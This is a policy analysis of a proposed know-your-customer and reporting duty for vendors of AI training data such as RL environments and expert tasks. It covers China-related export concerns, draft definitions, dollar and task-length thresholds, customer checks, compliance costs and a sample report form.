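Hovde, policy director of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends a gentler start. She wants BIS to build relationships with data-annotation companies, learn about their overseas operations and teach them to comply with export controls. She also wants the bureau to assess whether to control the more sophisticated software vendors sell for managing training data. She acknowledges that much of the trade lies outside the bureau's authority, though some datasets may eventually contain technology that export controls already cover.

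Hovde's other main proposal is to require more foreign investors in vendors to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Vendors work closely with developers and learn which abilities they are trying to improve, so a foreign investor could learn this too. She does not want to cut American vendors off from the global market, because if they lost it to Chinese competitors, the United States would lose sight of an important part of how other countries build AI.

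Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to use federal contracts as leverage. He argued that a company doing business with the government should not also help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI" (King 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of such companies in 2025, a designation Tencent disputes.

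A contract condition could work without a general reporting duty, since each contractor would have to check its own customers against the list. Its effect would depend on how much a vendor valued its government work. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese account that accuses American politicians of forcing companies to choose, notes that Surge's contracts with the Army and Air Force were small. Mercor, which reportedly won a government contract in July, would lose fairly little by giving up its few Chinese customers. AfterQuery depends far more on China and would lose much more.

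According to Townhall, *American AI Advantage Is for Sale*, a report by the non-profit Consumer Action for a Strong Economy (CASE), urges Congress and the administration to consider targeted restrictions on sales of advanced, proprietary training products to Chinese developers, particularly those linked to the Communist Party or the military. At a minimum, CASE wants federal contractors that do sensitive AI work to disclose when they also help strategically important Chinese companies improve their AI. It would exempt public research, ordinary business information and open academic datasets. This would spare universities and publishers, but "advanced" still needs a definition, because a vendor could otherwise claim that almost any ready-made dataset is too old to qualify.

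Congress has described the problem but has not settled on a remedy. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The report found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains those models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, it makes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. The recommendations fall under headings about developing American alternatives, monitoring the models in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying and working with allies, and none of the headings mentions data vendors.

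The same investigation shows why a duty aimed at Chinese buyers would also affect others. Moonshot publicly releases the weights of some of its models, and the American company Cursor built a coding model on one of them, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. If American data improved the Moonshot model, Cursor benefited too.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objects that the trade makes ordinary commercial sense because American companies supply expert work and Chinese companies supply cheap, large-scale annotation. It argues that cutting the link would raise costs for both, and that political pressure would make foreign partners distrust American companies and strengthen China's resolve to rely on its own technology.

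The warning about self-reliance is the most persuasive part, since Chinese investors are already backing domestic vendors such as UniPat. The appeal to market logic is weaker because, as Hovde points out, government rules can require Chinese AI companies to use data processed in mainland China.

The vendors have said little in their own defence. When Forbes approached Mercor, AfterQuery and Surge, none denied selling to Chinese developers, according to Roko's Basilisk. Mercor had hired a manager to look after customers in the region, and Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet executives. No vendor appears to have taken a public position on a know-your-customer duty.

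### Watching dangerous subjects

Some tasks in biology and hacking would be worrying no matter who bought them. For these subjects, the duty would have to cover every customer and order size, and include plain question-and-answer data that doesn't involve agents.

Hausenloy and colleagues discuss such controls separately from their KYC proposal, suggesting licences, background checks, payment barriers and limits on publishing particularly dangerous datasets. These measures resemble controls on hazardous materials more than controls on bank accounts, because they depend first on what the product is and then on who wants it.

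Covered sales would be easier to define for biology than for hacking. A regulator could list subjects such as making a virus more transmissible, and few vendors outside biology would ever sell tasks on them. No similar list would separate hacking from ordinary programming. According to ChinaTalk, vendors buy companies' private code, including records of the bugs and the engineers' fixes. A task might give the model the faulty version and reward it for repairing the fault. With the same code and a different grader, it could reward the model for using the fault to break in.

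A regulator could decide which tasks the duty covers by what their graders reward. The duty would then cover a task that awards points for gaining unauthorised access to a computer, but not one that awards them for passing ordinary software tests. Vendors could apply this rule easily because they write the graders. It would still miss some risk, because a model that learns to repair security faults also learns to recognise them.

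Many buyers on such a list would have good reasons to buy. Companies that test models for dangerous abilities need dangerous tasks, and so do developers training a model to refuse them. Hausenloy and colleagues make a similar point about racist text, which a model may need in its training data to recognise it. The government might let known laboratories and testing organisations register once, so that it could focus on unfamiliar buyers.

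### Writing the definitions

No government appears to have published definitions for a duty on data vendors. For illustration, a draft meant mainly to find agent projects might say:

- A **data vendor** is anyone who, for money or anything else of value, supplies RL environments or expert tasks for training or testing an AI model, supplies people to make them, or arranges such a supply.
- An **RL environment** is software that someone has made or adapted so that a model can act in it, start again from the same point and receive a score.
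- An **expert task** is a problem written by a skilled person and supplied with a grader, a scoring guide or a worked solution.

The draft defines vendors by what they sell because the industry has no clear boundaries. Hausenloy and colleagues count Surge and Scale AI as data vendors, but also picture agencies such as Getty Images, the magazine *TIME* and online data marketplaces. A duty aimed at agents does not need a photo library's sales records. *rl market*, rosikand's personal web page on the industry, also describes brokers who introduce start-ups to staff at AI developers without handling any data themselves. The words "arranges such a supply" would include them.

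Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions a model can take together with the surroundings that determine their effects. That definition is accurate but could describe any program, including an ordinary copy of Excel. The draft therefore covers only software that someone made or adapted for a model. It also avoids counting environments, because some people in the trade call a single container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

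The word "task" causes similar trouble. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, the platforms where experts find this work use it for any self-contained piece of paid labour, such as correcting or rating a model's answer. If a law adopted that meaning, a vendor might have to count every rating of a chatbot's reply.

The draft includes worked solutions because some buyers do not want the grader. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, by seanzcai, describes developers that keep their own environments and ask vendors for records of the reasoning that leads to a correct result, which they can then train their models to imitate. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the leaders tend to prefer this kind of training because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. A definition that required a grader would miss some of the newer developers that officials know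 least about.

### Trying the draft on difficult cases

The draft covers staffing firms that supply people to make environments or tasks, even if the firm delivers neither itself. Bianet describes Mercor, Surge and similar platforms as labour middlemen. If a developer hires 40 accountants through one of them to write tasks in the developer's own software, the platform is covered because it supplied the accountants. The draft does not cover an agency that sends the same developer a bookkeeper to keep its accounts. A platform might not know what its accountants wrote, so it could report only their professions and hours worked.

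Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs a hub of environments that developers can download for free. The draft leaves out these downloads because nobody pays for them, and there would be no customer to identify anyway. But Prime Intellect also pays bounties to people who build environments for the hub, which would make them vendors under the draft. It would be sensible to exempt work that the buyer promptly publishes, because officials can then see it for themselves. Few developers would abuse the exemption to hide a project, since publishing an environment also gives it to their competitors. For dangerous subjects, though, an open hub leaves a serious gap that know-your-customer checks cannot close, and a government would have to consider limits on publication instead.

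A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing models, but a customer that receives the tasks and the grader can also train on them. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for training environments built from well-known benchmarks. The draft therefore covers testing as well as training. It could exempt a benchmark maker that keeps the tasks to itself, runs the customer's model and returns only the scores.

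**A software company copying its own product.** Suppose Salesforce built a training copy of its customer database for an AI developer. It might charge nothing, because it would benefit if agents learned to use its product well. The draft covers this exchange with the words "anything else of value", but a dollar threshold would miss it if the price were zero. The draft would not cover an ordinary Salesforce subscription, because nobody adapted it for a model, or a copy that Salesforce used to train its own model, because no sale takes place. Cursor can turn records of its users' work into training tasks, and it would also have no vendor to report it.

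An off-the-shelf set of problems with graders fits the definition easily, but the individual sales may be small. A vendor that sells to ten customers for $100,000 each earns as much as it would from a large custom contract, without making a single large sale. Such a vendor could describe the product once and then send a list of its buyers every quarter. The draft would not cover a collection of labelled photographs, which is acceptable if the purpose is to search for agents. A duty meant to keep American expertise out of China would probably need a wider definition.

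### Setting the threshold

Setting a dollar threshold requires knowing what vendors charge, and the best public evidence comes from Barber and Denain's interviewees. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, although a very complex programming task can occasionally cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. One researcher had seen several between $300,000 and $500,000.

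Suppose a developer wants 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each, or $5 million in total, and the law requires a report on any contract worth $500,000 or more. The developer can avoid triggering a report by splitting the purchase into eleven equal contracts of about $455,000.

If all eleven contracts are with the same vendor, the law can require the vendor to add them up. The total would have to cover a period such as twelve months, because a customer that pays $450,000 every quarter spends $1.8 million in a year. It would also have to include purchases by all companies with the same beneficial owner, or the developer could sign each contract through a different subsidiary.

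Eleven contracts with eleven vendors are harder to detect, since no vendor sees more than one. Only an agency that receives reports from all of them could work out the total, and only if vendors also reported sales below $500,000. The law could set a low threshold for filing a short report and a higher one, based on a customer's total purchases, for closer review by the agency. With a filing threshold of $100,000, the developer would need at least 51 vendors to hide the whole $5 million. An industry with dozens of sellers might just have that many, but the developer would have to check the quality of every vendor's graders, which is among the hardest parts of the business.

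A low filing threshold would be manageable, at least for now. If 35 environment start-ups, roughly the number that Kourabi and Patel counted, each reported on three customers every quarter, the agency would receive 420 short reports a year. The large labelling firms would add more, but the total would be tiny compared with the number of accounts that the cloud proposal would have covered.

But money is a poor measure of how much a purchase could improve a model. At the prices above, $500,000 could buy 2,500 simple tasks or 25 very complex ones. Exclusivity distorts the measure further, because exclusive contracts cost four to five times as much as contracts that let the vendor resell. A package that costs $450,000 without exclusivity would cost $1.8 million to $2.25 million with it. A dollar threshold could catch a developer that paid for exclusivity and miss one that bought the same material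 for less. The developer it missed might be the Chinese customer that the China hawks have in mind.

A regulator could instead count tasks, list subjects or measure how long each task takes. The table below applies all four methods to five invented orders, using Barber and Denain's prices.

| Invented order | Cost | $500,000 or more | 1,000 tasks or more | Listed subject | 100 or more tasks of at least four hours |
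|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 spreadsheet tasks of ten minutes each, at $200 | $1 million | Report | Report | No report | No report |
| 300 day-long tasks across email, chat and accounts, at $2,000 | $600,000 | Report | No report | No report | Report |
| Two copies of Slack-like software, without tasks | $600,000 | Report | No report | No report | No report |
| 1,500 ready-made finance problems of half an hour each, at $200 | $300,000 | No report | Report | No report | No report |
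| 200 one-hour tasks that reward breaking into computers, at $1,000 | $200,000 | No report | No report | Report | No report |

The number of tasks is the worst measure for identifying orders meant to train agents. It misses the order that looks most like agent training and includes the short spreadsheet tasks, which might only improve a formula assistant. Vendors could also change the count by combining several problems into one task, or by selling software in which customers write their own tasks. A count is somewhat useful for ready-made datasets, where the price is not very informative.

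A subject list would work well for finding dangerous material but would be almost useless for the duty's other purposes. A government could add the list to any of the other thresholds, with no minimum size, and expect few extra reports as long as it defined hacking narrowly.

Task length is the best sign that a customer is building an agent. A regulator could define it as the time a skilled person needs to finish the task. Good vendors may already have this figure, since one way to prove that a difficult task is possible is to have a second expert solve it without seeing the answer. Vendors could still understate the time, or split a long task into stages that the customer rejoins. Task length also does not apply to software sold without tasks.

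For undeclared agent projects, a sensible rule would require a report when a customer's purchases over twelve months reach a modest sum, or when they include a substantial number of long tasks, however cheap. The dollar threshold would catch the two copies of Slack-like software, which a test of task length alone would miss. A rule meant to keep data from China would work better with a list of buyers and no minimum purchase.

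These figures would soon be out of date. Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year, and the range of customers may also widen. In his talk, Foody showed an environment built with lawyers from leading firms and reported large gains on legal tasks from modest amounts of computing. If law firms and banks start buying environments to adapt models for their own use, a threshold that now produces a few hundred reports a year could produce thousands, mostly about companies not suspected of hiding anything.

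## Checking who the customer is and what it will do with the purchase

Once a sale falls within the duty, someone at the vendor has to carry out the checks. Suppose an environment vendor in San Francisco has ten employees, one of whom doubles as its compliance officer. The vendor receives an order from a Singapore software company it has never dealt with. The company wants 300 day-long tasks across email, chat and accounting software, at $2,000 each, and says it is building an assistant for small businesses.

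No law sets out a procedure for her, but she could assemble one from American rules for other trades. The cloud proposal covers identity checks. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, come with guidance on suspicious buyers. The Justice Department's 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, covers audits and record-keeping. It restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries, or companies tied to them, access to large quantities of Americans' health, genetic, financial and similar data. The rule would rarely apply to graded accounting tasks, but it might cover a set built from real patients' records.

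### Establishing who the buyer is

The officer starts with the identity details listed in the cloud proposal and should add the place of delivery. Vendors usually deliver environments as files, so she needs to know who owns the storage account that will receive them and who can download from it. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, publishes a list of "red flags", or signs that a buyer may plan to divert a product. One is an order with a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. The equivalent for data would be an invoice to a Singapore company and an upload to somebody else's storage account.

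The vendor next verifies what the customer has told it. Under BIS's export guidance, an exporter that sees no red flags may rely on the customer's word unless a regulation expressly requires more. The cloud proposal would make providers verify the details before opening an account, which is the better model for data vendors. *The Singapore side door*, published by The Next Web, reports that Anthropic told Congress it suspected Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, few enough for each to look like an ordinary user. Just Security describes a separate disclosure in which Anthropic accused three other Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

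It is harder to keep up a false identity while negotiating a $600,000 contract than while filling in an online sign-up form. The officer can look the company up in Singapore's business register, call a phone number she found herself, and ask the buyer's engineers to join a video call. A front company that employs real engineers could still pass these checks, so she also has to find out who owns the buyer.

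She asks for a chart of every owner up to the person or parent company at the top, and checks each layer against public registers where she can. An American buyer may be harder to check than a Singaporean one, because Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, does not publish who owns its companies.

Existing rules set different ownership thresholds. The cloud proposal uses 25 percent ownership or substantial control. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. BIS's Affiliates Rule, published in September 2025 and now suspended, uses 50 percent or more and adds together the shares of all listed owners. If one listed company held 30 percent of the Singapore buyer and another held 25 percent,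 the rule would cover the buyer because their combined share would be 55 percent.

A rule for data vendors would need to say how to count indirect ownership, or two vendors could reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 60 percent of the Singapore buyer. Multiplying the two gives the listed company a 36 percent interest, which is less than a majority. But the US Treasury's similar test for sanctions treats each majority-owned company as if it were itself on the list, so the buyer would be covered.

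The officer then searches for the buyer, its owners and its directors on government lists. Exporting a controlled item to a company on the Entity List requires a licence, whereas the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, mainly limits whom the Pentagon may deal with. She should also search for former names. Z.ai, which Kourabi and Patel believed was a customer of Surge, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. Whether the listing would affect a sale of training data depends on whether export law covers the data.

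### When the parent is a listed Chinese group

An ownership check may trace a customer to a Chinese parent such as Tencent. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, all three of which are on the 1260H list. OpenAI and Google confirmed the sales, which were legal. According to The Next Web, existing rules blocked direct access to a few of the most advanced models but did not generally prohibit companies headquartered in China from using American AI.

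OpenAI's defence was that it serves Chinese-owned companies only where it can apply its safeguards and detect abuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper. It had some evidence that these safeguards work. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI said after the newspaper contacted it that it had suspended access for Alibaba-affiliated users the month before. It suspected them of distillation, which means training a rival model on a leading model's answers.

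A data vendor cannot rely on this defence because it cannot suspend a customer's access to tasks it has already delivered. It therefore has more reason than OpenAI to resolve its doubts about a buyer's parent company before the sale.

Anthropic applies its ownership test wherever the customer operates. It argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a company's location or its staff's preferences make this hard to resist. The Chinese government also looked beyond the place of registration when it claimed jurisdiction over Manus, an AI company registered in Singapore, because Manus still had a presence in China (Fortune, 2026).

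The subsidiary's promise to keep the tasks in Singapore would offer little protection, because the parent company could train its main model on them there without breaking the promise. *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025) cites two people who said Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese groups training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia.

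An ownership test can also misclassify buyers. It would treat a Singapore accounting firm with mostly Chinese investors like an arm of Tencent, and could miss a company that Tencent effectively runs with a 40 percent stake. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by covering control as well as ownership. These errors matter less in a reporting duty than in a ban, since the accounting firm would still get its tasks and the vendor would only file an unnecessary report. For a duty that only requires checks and reports, it makes sense to look through every subsidiary and record the parent's name as well as the buyer's.

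The buyer's legal position could also change soon. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule would extend export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by parties on the Entity List and certain other lists. Being on the Pentagon's list alone would not trigger the rule. But the Trump administration has considered adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If it added Tencent and let the suspension end, Tencent's majority-owned subsidiaries in Singapore would face the same restrictions, even if BIS did not name them.

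Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do while the rule is suspended. Under the newest of BIS's red flags, an exporter who knows that a foreign buyer has a listed owner must work out what percentage that owner holds or, if it cannot, obtain any licence required. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that this duty still applies. BIS's own text, which seems the better authority, marks the red flag as suspended along with the rest of the rule. The officer has already drawn the ownership chart, so the disagreement creates no extra work for her.

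### What a vendor can know about the use

The officer now asks for an end-use statement, a signed declaration of what the customer will do with the purchase and who else will receive it. Export law offers a partial precedent for asking about AI. Under one of the red flags in the published guidance, companies that rent out computing to help train certain powerful models for customers based outside a group of favoured countries should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. The flag was introduced with the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. BIS later said it would rescind the rule, but the flag remained in the guidance.

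The statement is more useful when the vendor can check more of it. The founder who could not easily say how customers used environments was talking only about the training method. Hovde says vendors learn which abilities their customers want to improve, but she bases this on close partnerships, in which the vendor helps build the systems that feed data to a model during training. Her examples come largely from announcements by OpenAI and Labelbox, a data company with an interest in making its partnerships sound close. Both accounts could be true, since a vendor can know which skill a customer wants to improve without knowing the training method.

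A vendor can also learn about a customer from the difficulty of the tasks it orders. Developers pay for tasks that suit their model's level, so a vendor working to order needs some idea of how well the model does. If the customer sends back pass rates, the vendor learns roughly how capable the model is. If the Singapore company complained that its model already solves 70 percent of the day-long tasks and asked for harder ones, the vendor would have good evidence that the company can build much more than a simple office assistant. A customer that wanted to hide its model's ability could test the tasks privately and report only which ones it rejected.

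The table sets out the questions a statement might ask, with the evidence a vendor would have for checking each answer.

| Question to the customer | What the vendor could compare the answer with |
|---|---|
| Which skills should the model gain? | The tasks and graders that the customer ordered |
| Will the model work through many steps without a person approving each one? | The length of the tasks, the software they involve and any pass rates the customer shares |
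| Are the tasks for training or only for testing? | The size of the order and requests for fresh tasks, neither of which is conclusive |
| Which companies will receive the tasks, and where will they run them? | The storage account and the names of people with access, but not later copies |
| Who will use the finished model, and will the customer publish its weights? | The customer's later announcements, if it makes any |

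The vendor can most easily check the first two answers, which are also the most useful for finding undeclared agent projects. It will have the most trouble checking who else receives the tasks, the answer that matters most for keeping expertise out of China. A vendor that sells an off-the-shelf dataset can check even less, because the buyer did not choose what went into it.

The officer can ask for supporting evidence. ACSS's *Export Controls Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025), a checklist for banks, recommends verifying end users and end uses through questionnaires, documents and direct inquiries. For the Singapore company, this might mean a product plan, the name of the team that will use the tasks and a call with its manager. BIS also advises banks to screen their customers' customers where appropriate, and the officer can likewise ask about the company's customers. If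 the company builds models for other businesses, she needs to know which businesses.

BIS's first red flag, a buyer's reluctance to discuss the end use, would work badly for training-data vendors. Leading AI developers guard their training plans closely, so the flag would apply to most of the best-known customers. A mismatch between the product and the buyer's line of business would be a better sign. BIS's example is a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers. Another useful sign would be a buyer who declines installation or user training that customers normally accept, because a developer with no experience of environments usually needs help to run them.

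BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind". A company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use, and a policy of avoiding bad news can make a penalty worse. Keeping the client's name from the experts on a project, as Mercor did, seems compatible with the guidance, as long as someone at the vendor knows the name and the purpose. A sales team that stopped asking about end use because the vendor had to report the answers would be self-blinding.

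### What makes a signed statement worth having

An unchecked end-use statement has some value, even though a customer that plans to deceive the vendor can sign a false one. It gives officials a specific claim to disprove, signed by a named executive, where otherwise they might have only a suspicion. Export law prohibits misrepresentation in export control documents, and a new duty could extend that prohibition to end-use statements. The prohibition would worry American executives more than foreign ones, who may be beyond the reach of American courts. Unchecked statements are therefore more useful against a hidden project in California than against a transfer to China.

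The statement also affects the vendor's liability. The EAR define "knowledge" as broadly as the cloud proposal does, and MassPoint notes that banks may not rely on customer assurances that they have reason to know are false. If the vendor's engineers have watched the Singapore company reject day-long tasks as too easy, a signed statement describing a simple assistant would not protect the vendor.

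Contract penalties could make lying more expensive, but only if the vendor might discover the lie. Suppose the Singapore company passes the tasks to a sister company, which saves the $600,000 it would have paid for its own copy. If the vendor has a 5 percent chance of finding out, the penalty would have to exceed $12 million for the transfer to lose money on average, because 5 percent of $12 million is $600,000. American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty so far out of proportion to the likely loss. If the chance of discovery were 50 percent, a penalty of a little over $1.2 million would be enough.

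So it would be better to improve detection than to write stricter contracts. An exporter of machine tools can visit the factory and see whether the machine is there, but a visit to the Singapore company would not show whether anyone else had a copy of the tasks. The vendor could put a different hidden string of characters in each customer's copy, much like the canary tokens that Hausenloy and colleagues describe, and use it to trace a leaked copy to its source. This would not help if the other company kept the copy private or removed the string. The vendor could also host the environment on its own servers so that the customer never receives the software or graders, but few leading developers would accept the logging that comes with it.

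As a compromise, the contract could let an independent auditor inspect the customer's training records and tell the vendor only whether they matched the statement. This would be excessive for most sales, but a vendor might insist on it for the few buyers whose answers it doubts most. A small vendor would have little power to insist, particularly if a competitor was willing to sell without an audit.

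The Justice Department's rule includes a less burdensome requirement. An American company that sells covered data to a foreign buyer outside the restricted countries must forbid the buyer by contract to resell the data to those countries or to people tied to them. The seller must report a known or suspected breach to the department within 14 days. A similar rule for training data would stop vendors from hiding a breach they knew about to keep a customer, though it would not help them discover one.

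Some customers will sign an honest statement and then change their plans. The Singapore company might start with an assistant that drafts invoices and decide six months later to let it run a client's accounts unsupervised, using the same 300 tasks. The statement should include a promise to tell the vendor if the purpose changes, and the vendor should ask again before each new order.

### Grading the risk, keeping records and checking again

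Under BIS's guidance, exporters should look for red flags, ask about any they find, and reconsider the sale in light of the answers. An exporter that still has concerns should refuse the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

In this case she has found two problems. The Singapore company did not mention its Chinese parent until she asked for the ownership chart, and it declined help with setting up the environments. Its manager explains that the company's engineers have already run similar environments from another vendor, which he names. This explains why it declined help, but it also means the company has bought more than she knew, which makes the story about a simple assistant less convincing. She might grade the customer as high risk, ask for a statement from the parent as well, and let the vendor's chief executive decide. A customer with a clear owner and a purpose that matched its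 tasks would need only a note in the file.

The rule should specify what a vendor must do when a high-risk customer is not on any list. If the vendor only had to report the sale, it could complete it without waiting for permission.

The vendor's records should let an official reconstruct the decision to sell. They should include the ownership chart, search results, end-use statement, emails about red flags and the reason for going ahead. They should also include an exact copy of what the vendor delivered, since an investigator will learn little from the label "accounting tasks" three years later. The cloud proposal would have providers keep records for two years after an account closes, while the Justice Department requires ten years for transactions under its rule. Export law requires five, which seems reasonable for training data. The tasks go out of date within months, but an investigation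 into a model trained on them could begin much later.

The Justice Department's rule has the strictest supervision requirements. Companies that engage in certain restricted transactions must run a written compliance programme that verifies and logs the type and volume of data, the identity and ownership of the parties, the end use and the method of transfer. A senior employee must certify the programme every year, and an independent auditor must examine it for each year in which the company makes such transactions. Independent audits make sense for data vendors too, since a vendor with two large customers would be strongly tempted to give both a low risk grade.

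The officer should repeat the checks when the customer's owner, delivery account or type of order changes, and search the lists again before every delivery. Some of BIS's red flags can point to a successor to a listed company. They include a new customer whose managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, or one that asks for an item designed for a customer that has since been listed. Suppose the government listed the Singapore company, and a month later a new company asked for a harder version of the same 300 tasks. The vendor would be better placed than anyone to notice the connection, because it had built the originals to order.

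### The cost to small and large vendors

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what these checks would cost a data vendor, so these figures are rough assumptions. Suppose the ten-person vendor has three customers that each order once a quarter. Writing the procedure and training colleagues takes 80 hours. Two straightforward customers take 15 hours each, the Singapore company takes 60, and the nine repeat orders take three hours each. The total for the first year is 197 hours, or about 1 percent of the staff's working time. At $150 an hour, plus $20,000 for a lawyer and an ownership database, the checks cost about $50,000, which is about 1.4 percent of revenue if each customer pays $300,000 a quarter.

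A large vendor might have 60 customers, 20 of them with complicated ownership, each ordering monthly. On the same assumptions, with 1,000 hours for software and training, the checks would take about 4,800 hours a year, or two and a half full-time jobs. With $500,000 for auditors, lawyers and databases, the cost would be about $1.2 million. For a vendor of Mercor's size, this would be about 0.1 percent of revenue.

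The burden relative to revenue would thus be about 14 times heavier for the small vendor, even without an annual audit, which could nearly double its bill. A standard procedure like the one Hausenloy and colleagues propose would narrow the gap, and a regulator could audit small vendors less often. The regulator could also check companies against the lists itself and give each one a registration number, so that a developer buying from ten vendors would go through the identity check only once.

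A large vendor has a harder time gathering what its employees know. BIS warns exporters that the law can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's. In a firm of ten, the compliance officer can ask everyone directly, but a firm that runs hundreds of projects needs a way for project managers to report what they hear about a customer's new plans, and someone senior enough to act on those reports.

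Lost sales could cost both vendors more than the paperwork. If the Singapore company refused to disclose its parent and took its order elsewhere, the small vendor would lose a third of its revenue. A duty that applied to every vendor would reduce this risk, because the buyer would face the same questions from any other American vendor, though not necessarily from a foreign one.

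## What a report would contain and what an agency could learn from it

A government would not need a file as full as the compliance officer's for every sale. It would need a short report from which an official could decide whether to ask for the rest. No government appears to have published a form for data vendors. For illustration, one might have these twelve fields:

| Field | What an official could learn | How easily it could be wrong | Does the vendor already hold it? |
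|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Whom to ask for more detail | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Customer and beneficial owner | Who gains the new ability, and which purchases belong together | The customer's name rarely, the owner's more often | The name, yes; the owner only after checks |
| Product type | Whether the customer can train by trial and error or only by imitating answers | Fairly easily, because trade terms vary | Yes |
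| Subject | What work the model will learn, and whether it is dangerous | Easily, through a vague label such as "productivity" | Yes |
| Number of tasks | The scale of the order | Easily, by merging or splitting tasks | Yes, unless it only supplied staff |
| Expected task length | How long the model may have to work alone | Fairly easily, because estimates differ | Often, from experts who tried the tasks |
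| Tools the agent may use | What the model could do besides produce text | Not easily, because the software contains them | Yes |
| Price | How much the customer has committed | Not easily, though a vendor could move part of it to another invoice | Yes |
| Exclusivity | Whether other developers may have the same tasks | Not easily, because the contract settles it | Yes |
| Delivery dates | When training could begin, and whether orders are speeding up | Not easily | Yes |
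| Stated end use | What the customer claims to be building | Very easily | Only if it asks |
| Onward transfer | Who else may train on the tasks | Very easily | Only if it asks |

Vendors can fill in most of the form from their contracts and invoices. They depend largely on the customer for the beneficial owner, the end use and any onward transfer, so an official should treat those entries as claims to test. The other entries are more reliable, although a vendor could describe its product vaguely to protect a valuable customer.

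The form should have vendors count the tasks that take under an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours, because an average can mislead. Suppose an order contains 290 tasks of ten minutes and ten tasks of forty hours. The average is about an hour and a half, which hides the ten tasks that most suggest the buyer is training an agent.

The tools field also needs some detail. Barber and Denain describe environments where a model calls a program's functions directly, controls a web browser by command, or looks at screenshots and operates the computer as a person would. Practice with screenshots could carry over to almost any office software. The form should also separate tools that only read from tools that act, since a model that can search a mailbox can do less harm than one that can send email from it.

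A twelve-field report is short by banking standards. American banks must file a 57-field currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed the law enforcement agencies that use these reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that about 75 percent of the agencies rarely or never use the industry code and about 60 percent rarely or never use the customer's gender, while 94 percent use the account number at least occasionally. Banks may leave some of the rarely used fields blank, but official guidance expects them to fill in whatever they know.

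Investigators mainly use cash reports to look people up, so they need identifiers more than descriptions. A government registration number for each customer would probably help an agency more than a long description of the product. The agency should drop any field its staff have not used within a year or two.

### One report, filled in

The Singapore company's order might produce this report:

| Field | Entry |
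|---|---|
| Vendor | Environment vendor in San Francisco, ten employees |
| Customer and beneficial owner | Singapore software company; majority owner is a Chinese technology group |
| Product type | RL environment with expert tasks and graders |
| Subject | Accounting and office administration |
| Number of tasks | 300 |
| Expected task length | All longer than four hours, most about eight |
| Tools the agent may use | Email, chat and accounting software; the model can send messages and post entries to the accounts |
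| Price | $600,000 |
| Exclusivity | None; the vendor may resell the tasks |
| Delivery dates | 100 tasks each on 1 March, 1 April and 1 May |
| Stated end use | "An assistant for small businesses" |
| Onward transfer | None planned |

An official would notice that the stated use does not fit the order well. An assistant that drafts an invoice when asked does not need training to work alone for eight hours or post entries to a company's accounts. The cloud proposal's report on large training runs has no field that would reveal this problem.

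The form also has no place for the two things that troubled the compliance officer, the company's silence about its Chinese parent and its refusal of installation help. Standard fields rarely capture this kind of evidence, but a vendor could describe it in a separate report of suspicious activity.

### Routine reports, suspicious reports and records on request

A government could require a report on every large sale, require one only when a sale makes the vendor suspicious, or have vendors keep records for officials to consult. American banks do all three, so there is evidence on how well each works.

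The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the banks' reports, received 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4 percent of the 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023. That figure misses some use, because some agencies search copies on their own systems, and an investigator can read part of a report in the search results without opening it. GAO also estimated that 96 percent of the agencies had used cash reports in the previous three years. Agencies search the reports as a database when they already have a suspect.

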